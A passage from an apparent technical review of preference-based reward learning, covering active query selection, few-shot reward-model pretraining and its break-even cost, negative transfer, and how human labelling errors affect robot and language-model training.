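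A good program therefore stops asking about pairs it has already settled. Zhao and Jun propose a simple rule that picks the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated m|

Suppose one pair has an estimated m of 2 with a margin of error of 1.5, and another has an estimate of 0.2 with a margin of 0.4. Subtracting each estimate from its margin of error gives scores of −0.5 and 0.2, so the program asks about the second pair. Choosing by margin of error alone would select the first pair, even though its predicted winner would be the same at the lowest plausible value of m, 0.5.

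The saving can be large. Suppose 20 pairs each test one of 20 features, with m equal to 1 for 19 of them and 0.1 for the last. An existing active method that chooses queries by the margin of error alone spreads them almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, its total is 20 / 0.1² = 2,000 queries, compared with 20 + 1 / 0.1² = 120 under the new rule. Random questions would also spread evenly over the pairs, so in this example the older method would be hardly better than asking at random.

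Zhao and Jun also analyse a more elaborate method that plans whole rounds of queries. They prove a minimum number of queries that any reliable method needs, and the main term of their guarantee is within a constant factor of that minimum. The factor grows when some answers are almost certain.

Several of the assumptions fail for neural reward models:

- The proof requires fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. A neural network changes its features as it learns, so the margins of error no longer have a guarantee behind them.
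- It requires the list of pairs to stay the same, whereas a learning agent keeps producing new behaviour.
- It assumes that people's errors follow a known formula. The more elaborate method also needs to know in advance how predictable the most one-sided answers are.
- It treats every pair as equally important. An agent may lose almost nothing by misjudging two nearly equal segments, but such pairs take up most of the queries.

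In the more elaborate method, the program must even ask the person all the questions from its main rounds again at the end, because the proof holds only if earlier answers don't influence which data the final estimate uses.

The simple rule nevertheless worked on Anthropic's data, which contains real comparisons of chat responses. Zhao and Jun kept a small language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top of it, choosing 50 comparisons at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their rule again did better on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Choosing comparisons can therefore help when the reward is linear, both in theory and in experiments, though the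 gain in practice may be far smaller than in the 20-pair example.

### Fresh responses and chosen pairs

The largest reported saving comes from language models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion weights at Google DeepMind. They compared four ways of collecting and using preferences:

1. In offline training, the original model writes all the response pairs. The program collects every answer, fits a reward model and then trains the language model.
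2. In periodic training, the program repeats that process after every 25,600 answers, using responses from the latest model.
3. In online training, the program updates both models after every 64 answers. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, and the program asks about two of them at random.
4. The full method also trains online, but it asks about whichever of the 120 possible pairs has the highest ensemble disagreement. The ensemble consists of 100 small networks that share one large model, so it adds less than 5% to the number of weights.

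The full method matched offline training on 200,000 answers while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier active methods reportedly cut the number of answers needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

The tenfold saving combines the effects of online updating and choosing pairs. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous but give a number only for the combined gain. Comparing online training with random pairs to the full method isolates the effect of choosing pairs fairly well. The full method's reward model also has a larger final part, but the researchers checked that this didn't help the other versions.

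The gain from online updating is harder to interpret because the online versions also train the language model differently. They train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the offline version trains on random pairs. They also add a small positive amount to each training signal, which prevents a performance collapse seen in earlier online methods. Some of the tenfold reduction in human comparisons may therefore come from better training rather than better questions.

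Online updating also keeps the questions relevant, since the person compares responses that the current model might give. Hu and colleagues got a similar benefit on robots by asking about recent behaviour. Neither approach needs a measure of uncertainty to get this benefit.

Choosing pairs with high disagreement can avoid comparisons that reveal almost nothing. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Two responses drawn at random from 16 can easily say the same thing, so a selection rule has a lot of room to improve on random choice.

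A reward model based on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback, answered these queries in place of people. It also evaluated the final responses, so the study measures how quickly a model learns to write responses that this particular reward model rates highly. The simulated answers include random errors because the program draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. But those errors follow the same formula that the reward model assumes, and real people's errors may not follow it.

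The study's most striking number is a projected saving of 1,000 times, with one million answers doing the work of one billion. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to the results for each method, where n is the number of answers and a and b are fitted numbers. Nobody ran the billion-answer experiment, which would be 5,000 times as large as the offline run with 200,000. Over such a distance, a small error in b makes a large difference. The formula also assumes that every method's win rate keeps approaching 100%. The tenfold saving is a measured result, while the thousandfold one is a guess about where two curves will go.

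### When the predictable answer is more useful

In a second large study, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs can be worse than choosing at random. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models, so the quality varied widely. For each prompt, a program chose two of the 30 responses, and another language model judged which was better. They tested the data by training a reward model on it and, separately, by training a language model on it with direct preference optimization.

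The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The language-model column averages four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality.

| How the program picks the two responses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two that could each be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
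| Probable best and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models as not significant. By that standard, picking the most uncertain comparison was no better than picking at random for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model. The rules that look for strong responses did worse than random on both.

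DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for a large difference in quality, beat random selection on both tests. They produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set without active selection.

This seems to contradict the theory of informative questions, because the program can often predict which response will win when the difference in quality is large. DeltaQwen, an extreme case, pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-weight model with one from a 32-billion-weight model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It gave the best language-model result in the table, which can't have come from informative answers because no one judged any of the pairs.

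This is probably because the comparisons serve different purposes. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs, so each pair has to provide a good example and a clearly worse one, even if the choice between them is obvious. A reward model needs answers that reveal what the judge values. DeltaQwen's weak result for the reward model shows that a clear contrast isn't enough for this. Melikidze and colleagues attribute that result to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models.

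The difference in purpose also makes the study easier to reconcile with *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In that paper, the person's answers train a reward model, so asking about uncertain pairs is useful. The language model then learns partly from the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest, so it also gets clear contrasts. The source of the responses may matter too. Asghari and colleagues drew them all from one current model, while Melikidze and colleagues drew them from a fixed collection of 30.

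Like DeltaUCB, *UBP2*'s puzzling selection rule favours pairs where one side is likely to win and the prediction is uncertain. DeltaUCB's success suggests that the robot result wasn't just luck. However, *UBP2* trains a reward model, and large differences had a smaller advantage in reward-model training.

In Melikidze and colleagues' study, 30 models have to run on every prompt before the program can choose a pair, so the savings in comparisons are worthwhile only if judgements cost much more than computing. The results also depend on the training algorithm. With two alternatives to direct preference optimization, random selection did much better than in the table, though only with large amounts of data. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods and reached their top performance with fewer comparisons.

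### When choosing pays

Hejna and Sadigh's claim is fairly accurate for ensemble disagreement over a robot's whole replay buffer, which helps on some hard tasks but often makes no difference on easier ones. The claim is too broad for active querying in general. Choosing the questions is most likely to help when only a few numbers are unknown and the program can estimate its own uncertainty well, as in mini-golf, or when most of the available pairs would waste the person's time.

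Even then, choosing the questions may help little when the budget is small. It made little difference for CAPE's five questions, or for ANOLE's ten when the simulated teacher made few careless mistakes. For a neural reward model on a robot, random questions about recent behaviour are a sensible default, and a more complicated rule should be judged against them rather than against random questions about the whole buffer.

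To test whether choosing queries helps in few-shot learning, researchers would need to start every run from the same pretrained reward model and vary only the queries. They would draw pairs from either the whole buffer or recent behaviour, and choose among them at random, by disagreement, or by their likely effect on the agent's behaviour, giving six conditions. They would then count how many queries each condition needs to reach, say, 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

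Five runs per condition wouldn't be enough. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between runs, as *PEBBLE*'s did on one sweeping task, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 25 points. With 50 runs, the standard error falls to 8 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point gain. A rule that picks the most informative pairs may also pick the hardest ones to judge, so real people should give the answers, and skipped queries should count towards the budget. At 200 queries per run and four seconds per answer, 50 runs of all six conditions would take about 67 hours of human work.

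## What the earlier data cost, and how alike the tasks must be

Every run in that experiment would start from a reward model already trained on other tasks, and the 67 hours don't include that earlier training. Researchers disagree about whether it should count. Hejna and Sadigh call the multi-task setting "more realistic", because a robot that can only open doors is of little use, and a robot that has learned several tasks has data to reuse. *UBP2*, which trains from scratch, calls its own setting "a more realistic test of feedback sample efficiency".

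The two tests measure different amounts of human effort. Someone whose robot already does ten chores wants to know how many answers the eleventh will take. A laboratory with a new robot also has to collect the answers for the first ten.

Learning a new task without earlier data can also require tuning for that task. For each task, *UBP2* tuned how many steps ahead its planner looks. On the sweeping task, average success was 36.4% with 7 steps and 15.0% with 11. Someone with a new task would have to guess the right number or use a second query budget to find it.

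### Counting the earlier comparisons

For their main experiment, Hejna and Sadigh used ten Meta-World tasks in 25 versions each, with the objects and goals in different positions. They generated 6,000 comparisons per version, for a total of 1.5 million (10 × 25 × 6,000). Liu and colleagues give the same figure. *PrefO2O* puts the total at roughly ten thousand, which is about 150 times lower and doesn't match the original study.

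The behaviour came from programs that Meta-World's developers had written to solve each task. For every version, Hejna and Sadigh recorded 15 attempts by the program for that task, 25 by the same program aimed at the wrong positions, 10 by programs for other tasks and 2 with random actions. That makes 52 attempts per version and 13,000 in total. They added noise to the actions so that the attempts varied. They then used the true reward to decide every comparison.

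Their other experiments needed less data, though still far more than a person would supply for one task:

| Experiment | Earlier tasks | Comparisons per task | Total | Main source of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with the Panda arm | 75 targets | 6,000 | 450,000 | Random movement |
| Running at a set speed | 10 speeds | 40,000 | 400,000 | Agents trained on the true reward |
| Pushing a block | 16 targets | 20,000 | 320,000 | Agents trained to push |
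| Moving a point to a goal | 16 goals | 4,000 | 64,000 | Random movement |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 12 goals | 4,000 | 48,000 | Random movement |

### The break-even point

If people had answered all 1.5 million queries at four seconds each, they would have spent about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. At the pay rate Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017, that would have cost about $10,800. A company might well pay that, but it would want to know how many new tasks must use the data before collecting it saves any work.

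Let D be the number of earlier comparisons, s the queries needed to learn a new task from scratch and f the queries needed after pretraining. Each new task saves s − f queries, so

tasks needed to break even = D / (s − f)

For sweeping, the few-shot method used 2,500 queries and *PEBBLE* used 50,000. At a saving of 47,500 queries per task, it would take about 32 tasks to offset the 1,500,000 queries in the earlier data. The table repeats this calculation for the other test tasks, and then again with the smaller budgets that *UBP2* used for learning from scratch.

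| New task | Few-shot queries | *PEBBLE* queries | Tasks to break even | *UBP2* queries | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Open drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 | 5,000 | 375 |
| Unlock door | 500 | 10,000 | 158 | 2,500 | 750 |
| Press button | 500 | 10,000 | 158 | – | – |
| Close window | 200 | 4,000 | 395 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Close door | 200 | 4,000 | 395 | 500 | 5,000 |

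A robot that learned an equal mix of these six kinds of task would break even with *PEBBLE* after about 97 tasks, nearly twice the 50 that Meta-World contains.

Each budget in the *PEBBLE* column is 20 times the few-shot budget, which only partly matches the original experiments. Lee and colleagues gave *PEBBLE* up to 10,000 queries for pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for sweeping and for opening a drawer. For the drawer, the break-even point falls from 79 tasks to 63 with 25,000 queries and to 31 with 50,000. Lee and colleagues didn't test closing a window, closing a door or unlocking a door, so those three budgets come from Hejna and Sadigh's runs of *PEBBLE*.

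The last column understates the benefit of the few-shot method on the harder tasks because it assumes that both methods were equally successful. The few-shot method learned to sweep almost perfectly, while *UBP2* averaged 36.4% success over training. The comparison is fairer for closing windows and doors, where *UBP2* averaged over 90%, though if anything it overstates the few-shot method's benefit. The few-shot method's queries showed longer clips, so 200 of them contained as much behaviour as 500 of *UBP2*'s. Pretraining therefore didn't reduce the amount of behaviour a person had to watch on these two tasks, and by that measure it would never make up for the earlier data it required.

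### Labels that nobody has to give

Nobody answered the 1.5 million queries, because a computer can produce the earlier comparisons from existing records. Hejna and Sadigh describe how to do this from three kinds of record.

If the earlier data includes rewards, a simulated teacher can use them to label any pair of clips. When the reward has a known formula, it can be recalculated for each task, so one recording can be used for many tasks. For example, a random arm movement that ends 5 centimetres from one target and 40 from another is a good attempt at reaching the first and a poor attempt at reaching the second.

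If only the trained policies remain, pairs of segments can be labeled by assuming that each policy is best at its own task, but these labels are cruder. Suppose the task is opening a window. One segment from each of ten policies gives 45 possible pairs, but only the nine that include the window-opening policy get a label. Some of those labels will mean little, because a policy for closing the window may reach for the handle in the same way.

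Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's demonstrations of a task. The program can then use that function to label any pair of segments, although any mistake in it carries over to the labels. Demonstrations are often expensive to record, and Hejna and Sadigh note that they don't always match what people really prefer.

The reply is convincing for a robot maker that has kept its records, or for a laboratory that works in simulation. But Hejna and Sadigh tested only labels from known rewards, the cleanest of the three sources. Those labels require somebody to have written a reward function for each earlier task, which is the work preference learning is meant to avoid. The evidence therefore shows that a new task needs few human comparisons when ten earlier tasks had hand-written reward functions, but not that the same holds when the earlier tasks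 were taught by comparison or learned by copying demonstrations.

### How much earlier data is enough

The break-even figures also assume that pretraining needs all 1.5 million comparisons, and Hejna and Sadigh didn't test smaller numbers. It may need far fewer, because the 6,000 comparisons for each version of a task came from only 52 attempts, so many must repeat much the same information. If 30,000 were enough in total, pretraining would save as many comparisons as it used after one sweeping task, two drawer tasks or eight window tasks.

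*PrefO2O* tested the other extreme by retraining the few-shot method on 100 human labels for each of up to three earlier tasks, then giving it 100 human labels for the new one. The method did poorly on every task. This suggests that 300 earlier comparisons are too few for MAML, but the method also had at most three earlier tasks instead of ten, and 100 labels for the new task instead of the original 200 to 2,500 queries. The smallest workable number of earlier comparisons lies somewhere between 300 and 1.5 million, too wide a range to say whether people could supply them.

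The same study proposes a method that is meant to work with so little data and needs no answers about the new task at all:

1. A network turns each segment into a short list of numbers. It has a separate input layer for each task, so that robots with different joints can share the rest of the network.
2. For each judged pair, a second network compresses the difference between the two lists. Training makes these compressed differences look alike across tasks while still predicting which segment the person chose.
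3. On the new task, the program matches unjudged pairs to judged ones from earlier tasks by optimal transport, the technique that *PEARL* applies to raw states and actions. It copies the labels across and gives doubtful ones less weight.
4. A reward model trained on the earlier tasks provides the starting point, and the copied labels adjust it while the agent practises.

According to *PrefO2O*, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on correct labels for the new task. The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With *PEARL*, the arm succeeded twice at stacking and once at moving the object. Three hundred labels take a person about 20 minutes, so if these results hold up, the work saved on the first new task would make up for the work of collecting the earlier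 data.

Without answers about the new task, a method can work only when the scene and the earlier tasks together show what the goal is. Suppose a drawer starts half open. Whether the user wants it open or shut, the robot has the same earlier labels and sees the same drawer, so it will do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one of them. To get both right, it needs somebody to answer at least one question about the new task.

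### How similar the test tasks were

Pretraining can save queries only if the new task resembles the old ones, and in the main experiments it resembled them closely. Hejna and Sadigh's six Meta-World test tasks used the same robot arm as the training tasks. Some put objects in positions the training versions didn't cover, but they still involved moving a hand to an object and then moving the object.

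The running task was easier still, because the training speeds were 0.25 metres per second apart and left out only the test speed of 1.5. Suppose a reward model averaged the rewards for the two neighbouring speeds, 1.25 and 1.75. Ignoring the small penalty for large actions, its reward would be highest, and equally high, at every speed from 1.25 to 1.75. A robot that maximised it would be at most 0.25 metres per second off target, which leaves little for a few answers to correct. Running at 4 metres per second, or backwards, would be a much better test of how different a new task can be from the training tasks.

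Liu and colleagues changed the earlier task while keeping the new ones the same. On average over four new tasks, 77.8% of the transferred labels were correct when the source was pressing a button, and 76.1% when it was closing a faucet. The new task made a bigger difference, since accuracy was 87% for opening a window from either source but below 70% for sweeping. This is mild evidence that the choice of source matters little among tasks for the same arm. It doesn't cover distant sources, and Liu and colleagues warn that their method isn't suitable when the state and action descriptions are completely different.

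*PrefO2O* tries a larger change, taking the earlier tasks from one collection of simulated robots and the new task from another. Its own success rate fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Several earlier tasks generally worked better than one. Some single tasks were better sources than others, and the researchers attributed this to how closely each was related to the new task.

One result makes the comparison with rival methods hard to trust. The study reports that RL-VLM-F's labels also became much less accurate when the earlier tasks came from a different robot. But RL-VLM-F gets its labels from a vision-language model that judges images of the new task. It uses no earlier tasks, so changing them shouldn't have affected its accuracy.

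### When pretraining makes things worse

Negative transfer means that earlier training leaves an agent worse off than starting from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh expect it if a new task is very different from the earlier ones, though they didn't test this.

Hejna and Sadigh did see a milder problem when a person answered the queries for closing a door, where they describe pretraining as having held the reward model back. *PEBBLE* made real progress on this task, although it had failed completely at closing a window. They think this is because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. Their pretrained reward model gave more reward for taking hold of the handle first, which is useful for most doors and windows but unnecessary here. The handicap seems to shrink with more answers, since the few-shot method matched an agent trained on the true reward when a simulated teacher answered 200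 queries instead of the person's 100.

Pretraining could cause a worse failure by making the model learn a new task more slowly than an untrained model would. In the two-weight example of MAML, u sets how much one answer changes the prediction. Suppose the feature is how hard the robot grips, and grip made no difference in any earlier task. Changing the prediction based on grip would only have caused errors during pretraining, so the outer update might have lowered u to 0.1. If the new task is to pick up an egg, where grip matters, one answer moves the prediction only from 0.50 to 0.505. An untrained model that happened to start with u at 0.5 would reach 0.62.

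A task that reverses the old goal may be less of a problem for a reward model, since MAML can prepare it to change direction after one answer. Reversal can do real harm when a policy is transferred. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023), which used the true reward rather than preferences, took a policy from one running task and continued training it on four others. This did worse than learning from scratch on three of the four, including one that required the robot to run in the opposite direction. The study's proposed method used the old policy more selectively and did as well as learning from scratch on the reversed task.

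A method can avoid negative transfer even when some of the earlier tasks are irrelevant. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Task Offline Pretraining* (2023) varied both the number of earlier tasks and their relevance, again with ordinary rewards. Its method learns how much weight to give each earlier task. It always did better than a version trained on the new task alone, even when it had only less relevant tasks to learn from. When the new task was to press a button, the weight on an earlier task of pressing a button from above grew until it dominated.

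For reward models trained on preferences, Lin and colleagues' Indonesian test comes closest to a measured case. Joint training on Romance languages did slightly worse than no pretraining, though with 1,000 test prompts the gap is only about twice the sampling error. MAML did far better after training on the same languages, so their distance from Indonesian can't fully explain the result.

### Measuring the distance

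The missing experiment would set the distance between old and new tasks in advance and increase it until pretraining stopped helping. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) shows on a small scale how to do this. It trained agents in FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice, using three source environments whose responses to the agent's actions differed from a default version by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3. These are total variation distances, so at 0.3 the probability of an outcome could differ by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers included the 0.3 source to provoke negative transfer, and found that a method relying on the most informative source avoided it.

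With preferences, the reward has to vary too. The running task is a convenient place to start because the distance between tasks is a difference in speed. Researchers could pretrain on speeds up to 1.5 metres per second and test at 1.75, 2.5 and 4, and then on running backwards. They should separately test a reward that depends on something no earlier task rewarded, such as keeping the body level. If the egg example is right, a pretrained reward model should do worse on this test than on running backwards.

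At each distance, they would count the queries needed to reach 90% of the true-reward agent's return, with and without pretraining, and divide the count without pretraining by the count with it. A result of 5 means that pretraining cut the queries to a fifth, and anything below 1 is negative transfer. The runs without pretraining should use clips of the same length and the best current method for learning from scratch, since *PEBBLE* is no longer a strong baseline on easy tasks.

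Repeating the runs with 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 earlier comparisons would show how many pretraining needs, which is the number missing from the break-even formula. If a few thousand are enough for the tasks a robot's owner is likely to want next, then Hejna and Sadigh's setting is worth planning for, even where people have to answer every comparison. If pretraining needs hundreds of thousands, it makes sense only for those who already have rewards for the earlier tasks, and the results from training from scratch are a better guide for everyone else.

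## What changes when real people answer

A simulated teacher could answer every query in such an experiment almost instantly. It compares two numbers, so if one clip has a total reward of 12.41 and the other 12.40, it always picks the first. A person watching the same two clips may see no difference. People also misread clips, lose concentration, contradict themselves and skip questions. A query budget measured with a flawless simulated teacher doesn't account for wrong answers or the time people take to answer.

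### Hejna and Sadigh's trials

Hejna and Sadigh tested their few-shot method with human feedback on four tasks: moving a point to a hidden goal, moving a two-joint arm to a hidden position, closing a window and closing a door. One user, who already knew preference-based reinforcement learning and both collections of tasks, taught all four. On each task, the user trained two policies with the few-shot method and two with *PEBBLE*, all at the same time on one computer.

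| Task | Queries per policy | Queries per session | Answers for all four policies | Total time (minutes) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point | 36 | 6 | 144 | 22 | 9.2 |
| Move a two-joint arm | 48 | 8 | 192 | 28 | 8.8 |
| Close window | 64 | 8 | 256 | 45 | 10.5 |
| Close door | 100 | 10 | 400 | 60 | 9.0 |

The last column is the total time divided by the number of answers, counting skipped queries as answers. The result is about twice the three to five seconds that people took per answer in the 2017 experiments. People spent some of that time waiting for the policies to train, and Hejna and Sadigh couldn't separate the waiting from the answering. At ten seconds each, the 200 queries used to teach window closing in simulation would take a person 33 minutes instead of 13.

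With the same number of answers, the few-shot policies got closer to the hidden goals than *PEBBLE*'s did. *PEBBLE* made real progress on the door task but not on the window task. On both tasks, the user also skipped fewer queries and agreed with the true reward more often when teaching the few-shot method. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the pretrained reward model sends the arm towards the object early on, so the clips look more different. Near the end of the window task, for example, one few-shot query compared a closed window with an open one, while a *PEBBLE* query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Pretraining can therefore make queries easier as well as fewer. On the two-joint arm, where there is no object to touch, the two methods' queries were about equally difficult.

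Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, then taught the two-joint arm. Each trained one policy per method with 48 answers. The few-shot method did better than *PEBBLE* for all four users, but its performance declined once a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time, which means more than 12 wrong answers out of 48 if none were skipped. This threshold is approximate because it comes from so few people.

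The decline may be partly due to how the reward model adapts. If 12 of 48 answers are wrong, the model can reach its target of predicting 95% of the answers only by fitting at least ten of the wrong ones.

### Why the most uncertain pairs look alike

Hejna and Sadigh had to change their method for these trials because the two clips in the queries with the highest ensemble disagreement often looked identical to people. A reward model receives the robot's joint positions as exact numbers. After a few answers, all the models in the ensemble may score a hand on the handle above a hand across the table, but their predictions may still vary for two clips in which one joint differs by a few degrees. A person can't see that difference in a short video.

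A query about two nearly identical clips can be worth much less than a random one. If the program has no idea which clip is better, and the person picks the better one only 60% of the time, the answer provides 1 − h(0.6) = 0.03 bits, where h is the binary entropy function. If the program is already 80% sure which clip in a random pair is better, and the person answers correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting the expected answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. That answer provides h(0.77) − h(0.95) = 0.49 bits, about 17 times as much. Information gain would rank the two pairs correctly if the program had the person's error rate on each, but ensemble disagreement doesn't account for the person's errors.

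Hejna and Sadigh made three changes:

- Users could skip a query instead of guessing.
- The program asked more random questions. For the window and door, it chose the first half of all queries at random, instead of just the first session.
- The policies practised for longer between sessions, for 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. This gives the new clips more time to reflect what the current reward model encourages, so the user can correct its mistakes.

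The trials used these changes together, so they don't show how much each one helped. Longer practice also makes the person wait longer.

### Trials with 10 to 200 answers

In the human trials for *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole and a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 queries each. They used 200 queries to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and another 200 to teach a two-legged walker to use both legs.

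The 2017 team used 900 queries to teach a backflip, 18 times as many as *PEBBLE*. The comparison is rough because the two teams didn't measure backflips on a common scale, and *PEBBLE*'s teachers knew how the algorithm would use their answers. Those teachers could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction, which is better evidence that their answers controlled the behaviour.

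In *ANOLE*'s human trial, a participant taught two robots to run forwards or backwards and one of them to run in a chosen direction. Ren and colleagues ran each of the three tasks 20 times with ten queries per run, for 600 answers in total. The participant got 6.2% of them (about 37) wrong. If these mistakes were independent, only about 2% of runs would contain more than the two errors that *ANOLE* allows for, compared with about a third in the simulations.

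However, the task was easier than judging a video. The program drew each robot's path and the goal direction on a flat diagram, so the participant only had to pick the path that matched the direction better. People would probably make more mistakes when comparing two ways of walking or gripping.

### What a wrong answer costs

An answer that the program can't predict provides one bit if the person never makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the clips, it provides

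bits per answer = 1 − h(e)

For e = 0.2, h(e) is 0.72, which leaves 0.28 bits. The table applies the formula to finding the right task among 16 equally likely candidates, which takes four bits.

| Wrong answers (%) | Bits per answer | Minimum answers, on average, for four bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 6.2 | 0.66 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 14.4 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 138 |

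A 20% error rate therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least 3.6. The real increase would be larger, because the table assumes ideal questions and a program that makes perfect use of unreliable answers. Hejna and Sadigh's results began to decline at 75% agreement. At that rate, 48 answers provide at most nine bits, compared with 48 bits if none were wrong.

The table also shows why it is sensible to let people skip comparisons. When someone would be wrong 40% of the time, skipping loses almost no information and keeps a bad guess out of the reward model's training data. Mistakes matter less if they occur only on close calls, since ranking two nearly equal clips in the wrong order shouldn't change the agent's behaviour much.

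### What simulated mistakes reveal

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues measured how a teacher's mistakes affect the trained agent. They tested *PEBBLE* and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well when every preference was correct, even if the teacher skipped some queries or judged some pairs equal. They often did poorly when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers or chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. *PEBBLE* still beat Preference PPO in most cases, so the mistakes affected the methods' performance more than their ranking.

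On Quadruped, a teacher that called ties or skipped queries produced better results than a flawless one. Ties may help because a flawless teacher gives a definite preference even when two clips barely differ, while a tie label correctly trains the reward model to value them about the same.

Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing random ones on Quadruped, as in *PEBBLE*'s original tests, even though the simulated teacher declared more ties among the uncertain pairs. This seems to conflict with Hejna and Sadigh's experience, but the simulated teacher always recognized a tie, whereas a person who can't see a difference may guess.

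The simulated teacher also defines a close call differently from a person. Under *B-Pref*'s tie rule, which *RIME* (2024) also uses, two clips tie when their rewards differ by less than 10% of what the current agent gets on average over a clip of that length. If the agent gets 500 in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.5. Two clips can have the same reward but look very different, or the reverse, and none of *B-Pref*'s simulated faults depends on what a person can see in the video.

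*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses these five faults, picking one at random for each label. This is more varied than giving a teacher a single fault, but it doesn't represent someone who gets tired or can't see a small movement.

### Filtering wrong answers

A program can try to limit the harm from wrong answers after the person gives them. Label smoothing, a simple technique, trains the reward model to be less certain, for example by replacing a label of 1 with 0.9. Lee and colleagues found in *B-Pref* that it didn't help with wrong labels.

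RIME treats errors as random and looks for answers with an unusually high loss. If the reward model gave the person's choice a probability of only 2%, the loss is 3.9, which suggests a mistake. PrefVLM applies a similar test to labels from an embedding model.

This kind of filter is riskier with few answers. A correct answer also has a high loss when the reward model is wrong, and the model can learn most from those answers. For example, a pretrained model might confidently predict that a person will prefer clips in which the robot grasps a door handle, when the person actually prefers one in which it pushes the door shut. A filter might reject this answer as a mistake, even though it is the first sign that the new task is different. Other answers could make up for the rejected one in a set of 50,000, but they might not in a set of 50.

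### Asking questions people can answer

Another approach is to avoid pairs that people can't judge. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses skipped queries as training data. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers. Training moves two segments' lists closer together if the teacher found them too similar to compare, and further apart if the teacher gave a clear answer. The program then favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been more common than skips, and chooses among those by ensemble disagreement.

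The answers also help organize the lists. The program takes two clearly answered queries at a time and learns to place the two preferred segments close together and the two rejected segments close together. 100 clear answers therefore give it 4,950 pairs to learn from.

Mu and colleagues tested a method that avoids difficult pairs, using stored behaviour and a simulated teacher that skipped pairs of similar segments. Agents succeeded 57.8% of the time on average across seven manipulation tasks, compared with 45.7% for OPRL, an existing method that selects pairs by disagreement. When the teacher skipped pairs more readily, the averages fell to 54.6% and 40.3%. An agent trained on the true reward averaged 87.0%, so avoiding difficult pairs solves only part of the problem. The researchers also report that people found the chosen pairs easier to distinguish.

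*DAPPER* addresses the problem that clips from a single policy tend to resemble each other. It trains a new policy from scratch after each reward update and compares its behaviour with that of earlier policies. It also learns from past queries which pairs people can't judge. The policy then trains on

reward = 0.4 × preference reward + 0.6 × distinguishability

so that its behaviour will be easy to compare with what came before. In simulation, *DAPPER* needed fewer queries than earlier methods to teach a four-legged robot, and only it learned consistently when pairs became harder to judge. But it asks only ten queries per policy, and training each policy takes 300 rounds of 128 simulated episodes with 128 steps each, or about 4.9 million steps. This is reasonable in a fast simulator but far too much practice for a real robot.

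Some pairs are hard to judge even though the clips look different. *DAPPER* points out that a person may struggle to choose between two equally bad ways of walking. A program that selects pairs only by how different the clips look would still include such pairs.

### When a "wrong" answer isn't a mistake

All these error rates treat the benchmark's reward as the correct answer, but people may have good reasons to disagree with it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips after reading a description of the task and doing a short practice round. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a robot can earn a high reward while moving in a clumsy or indirect way.

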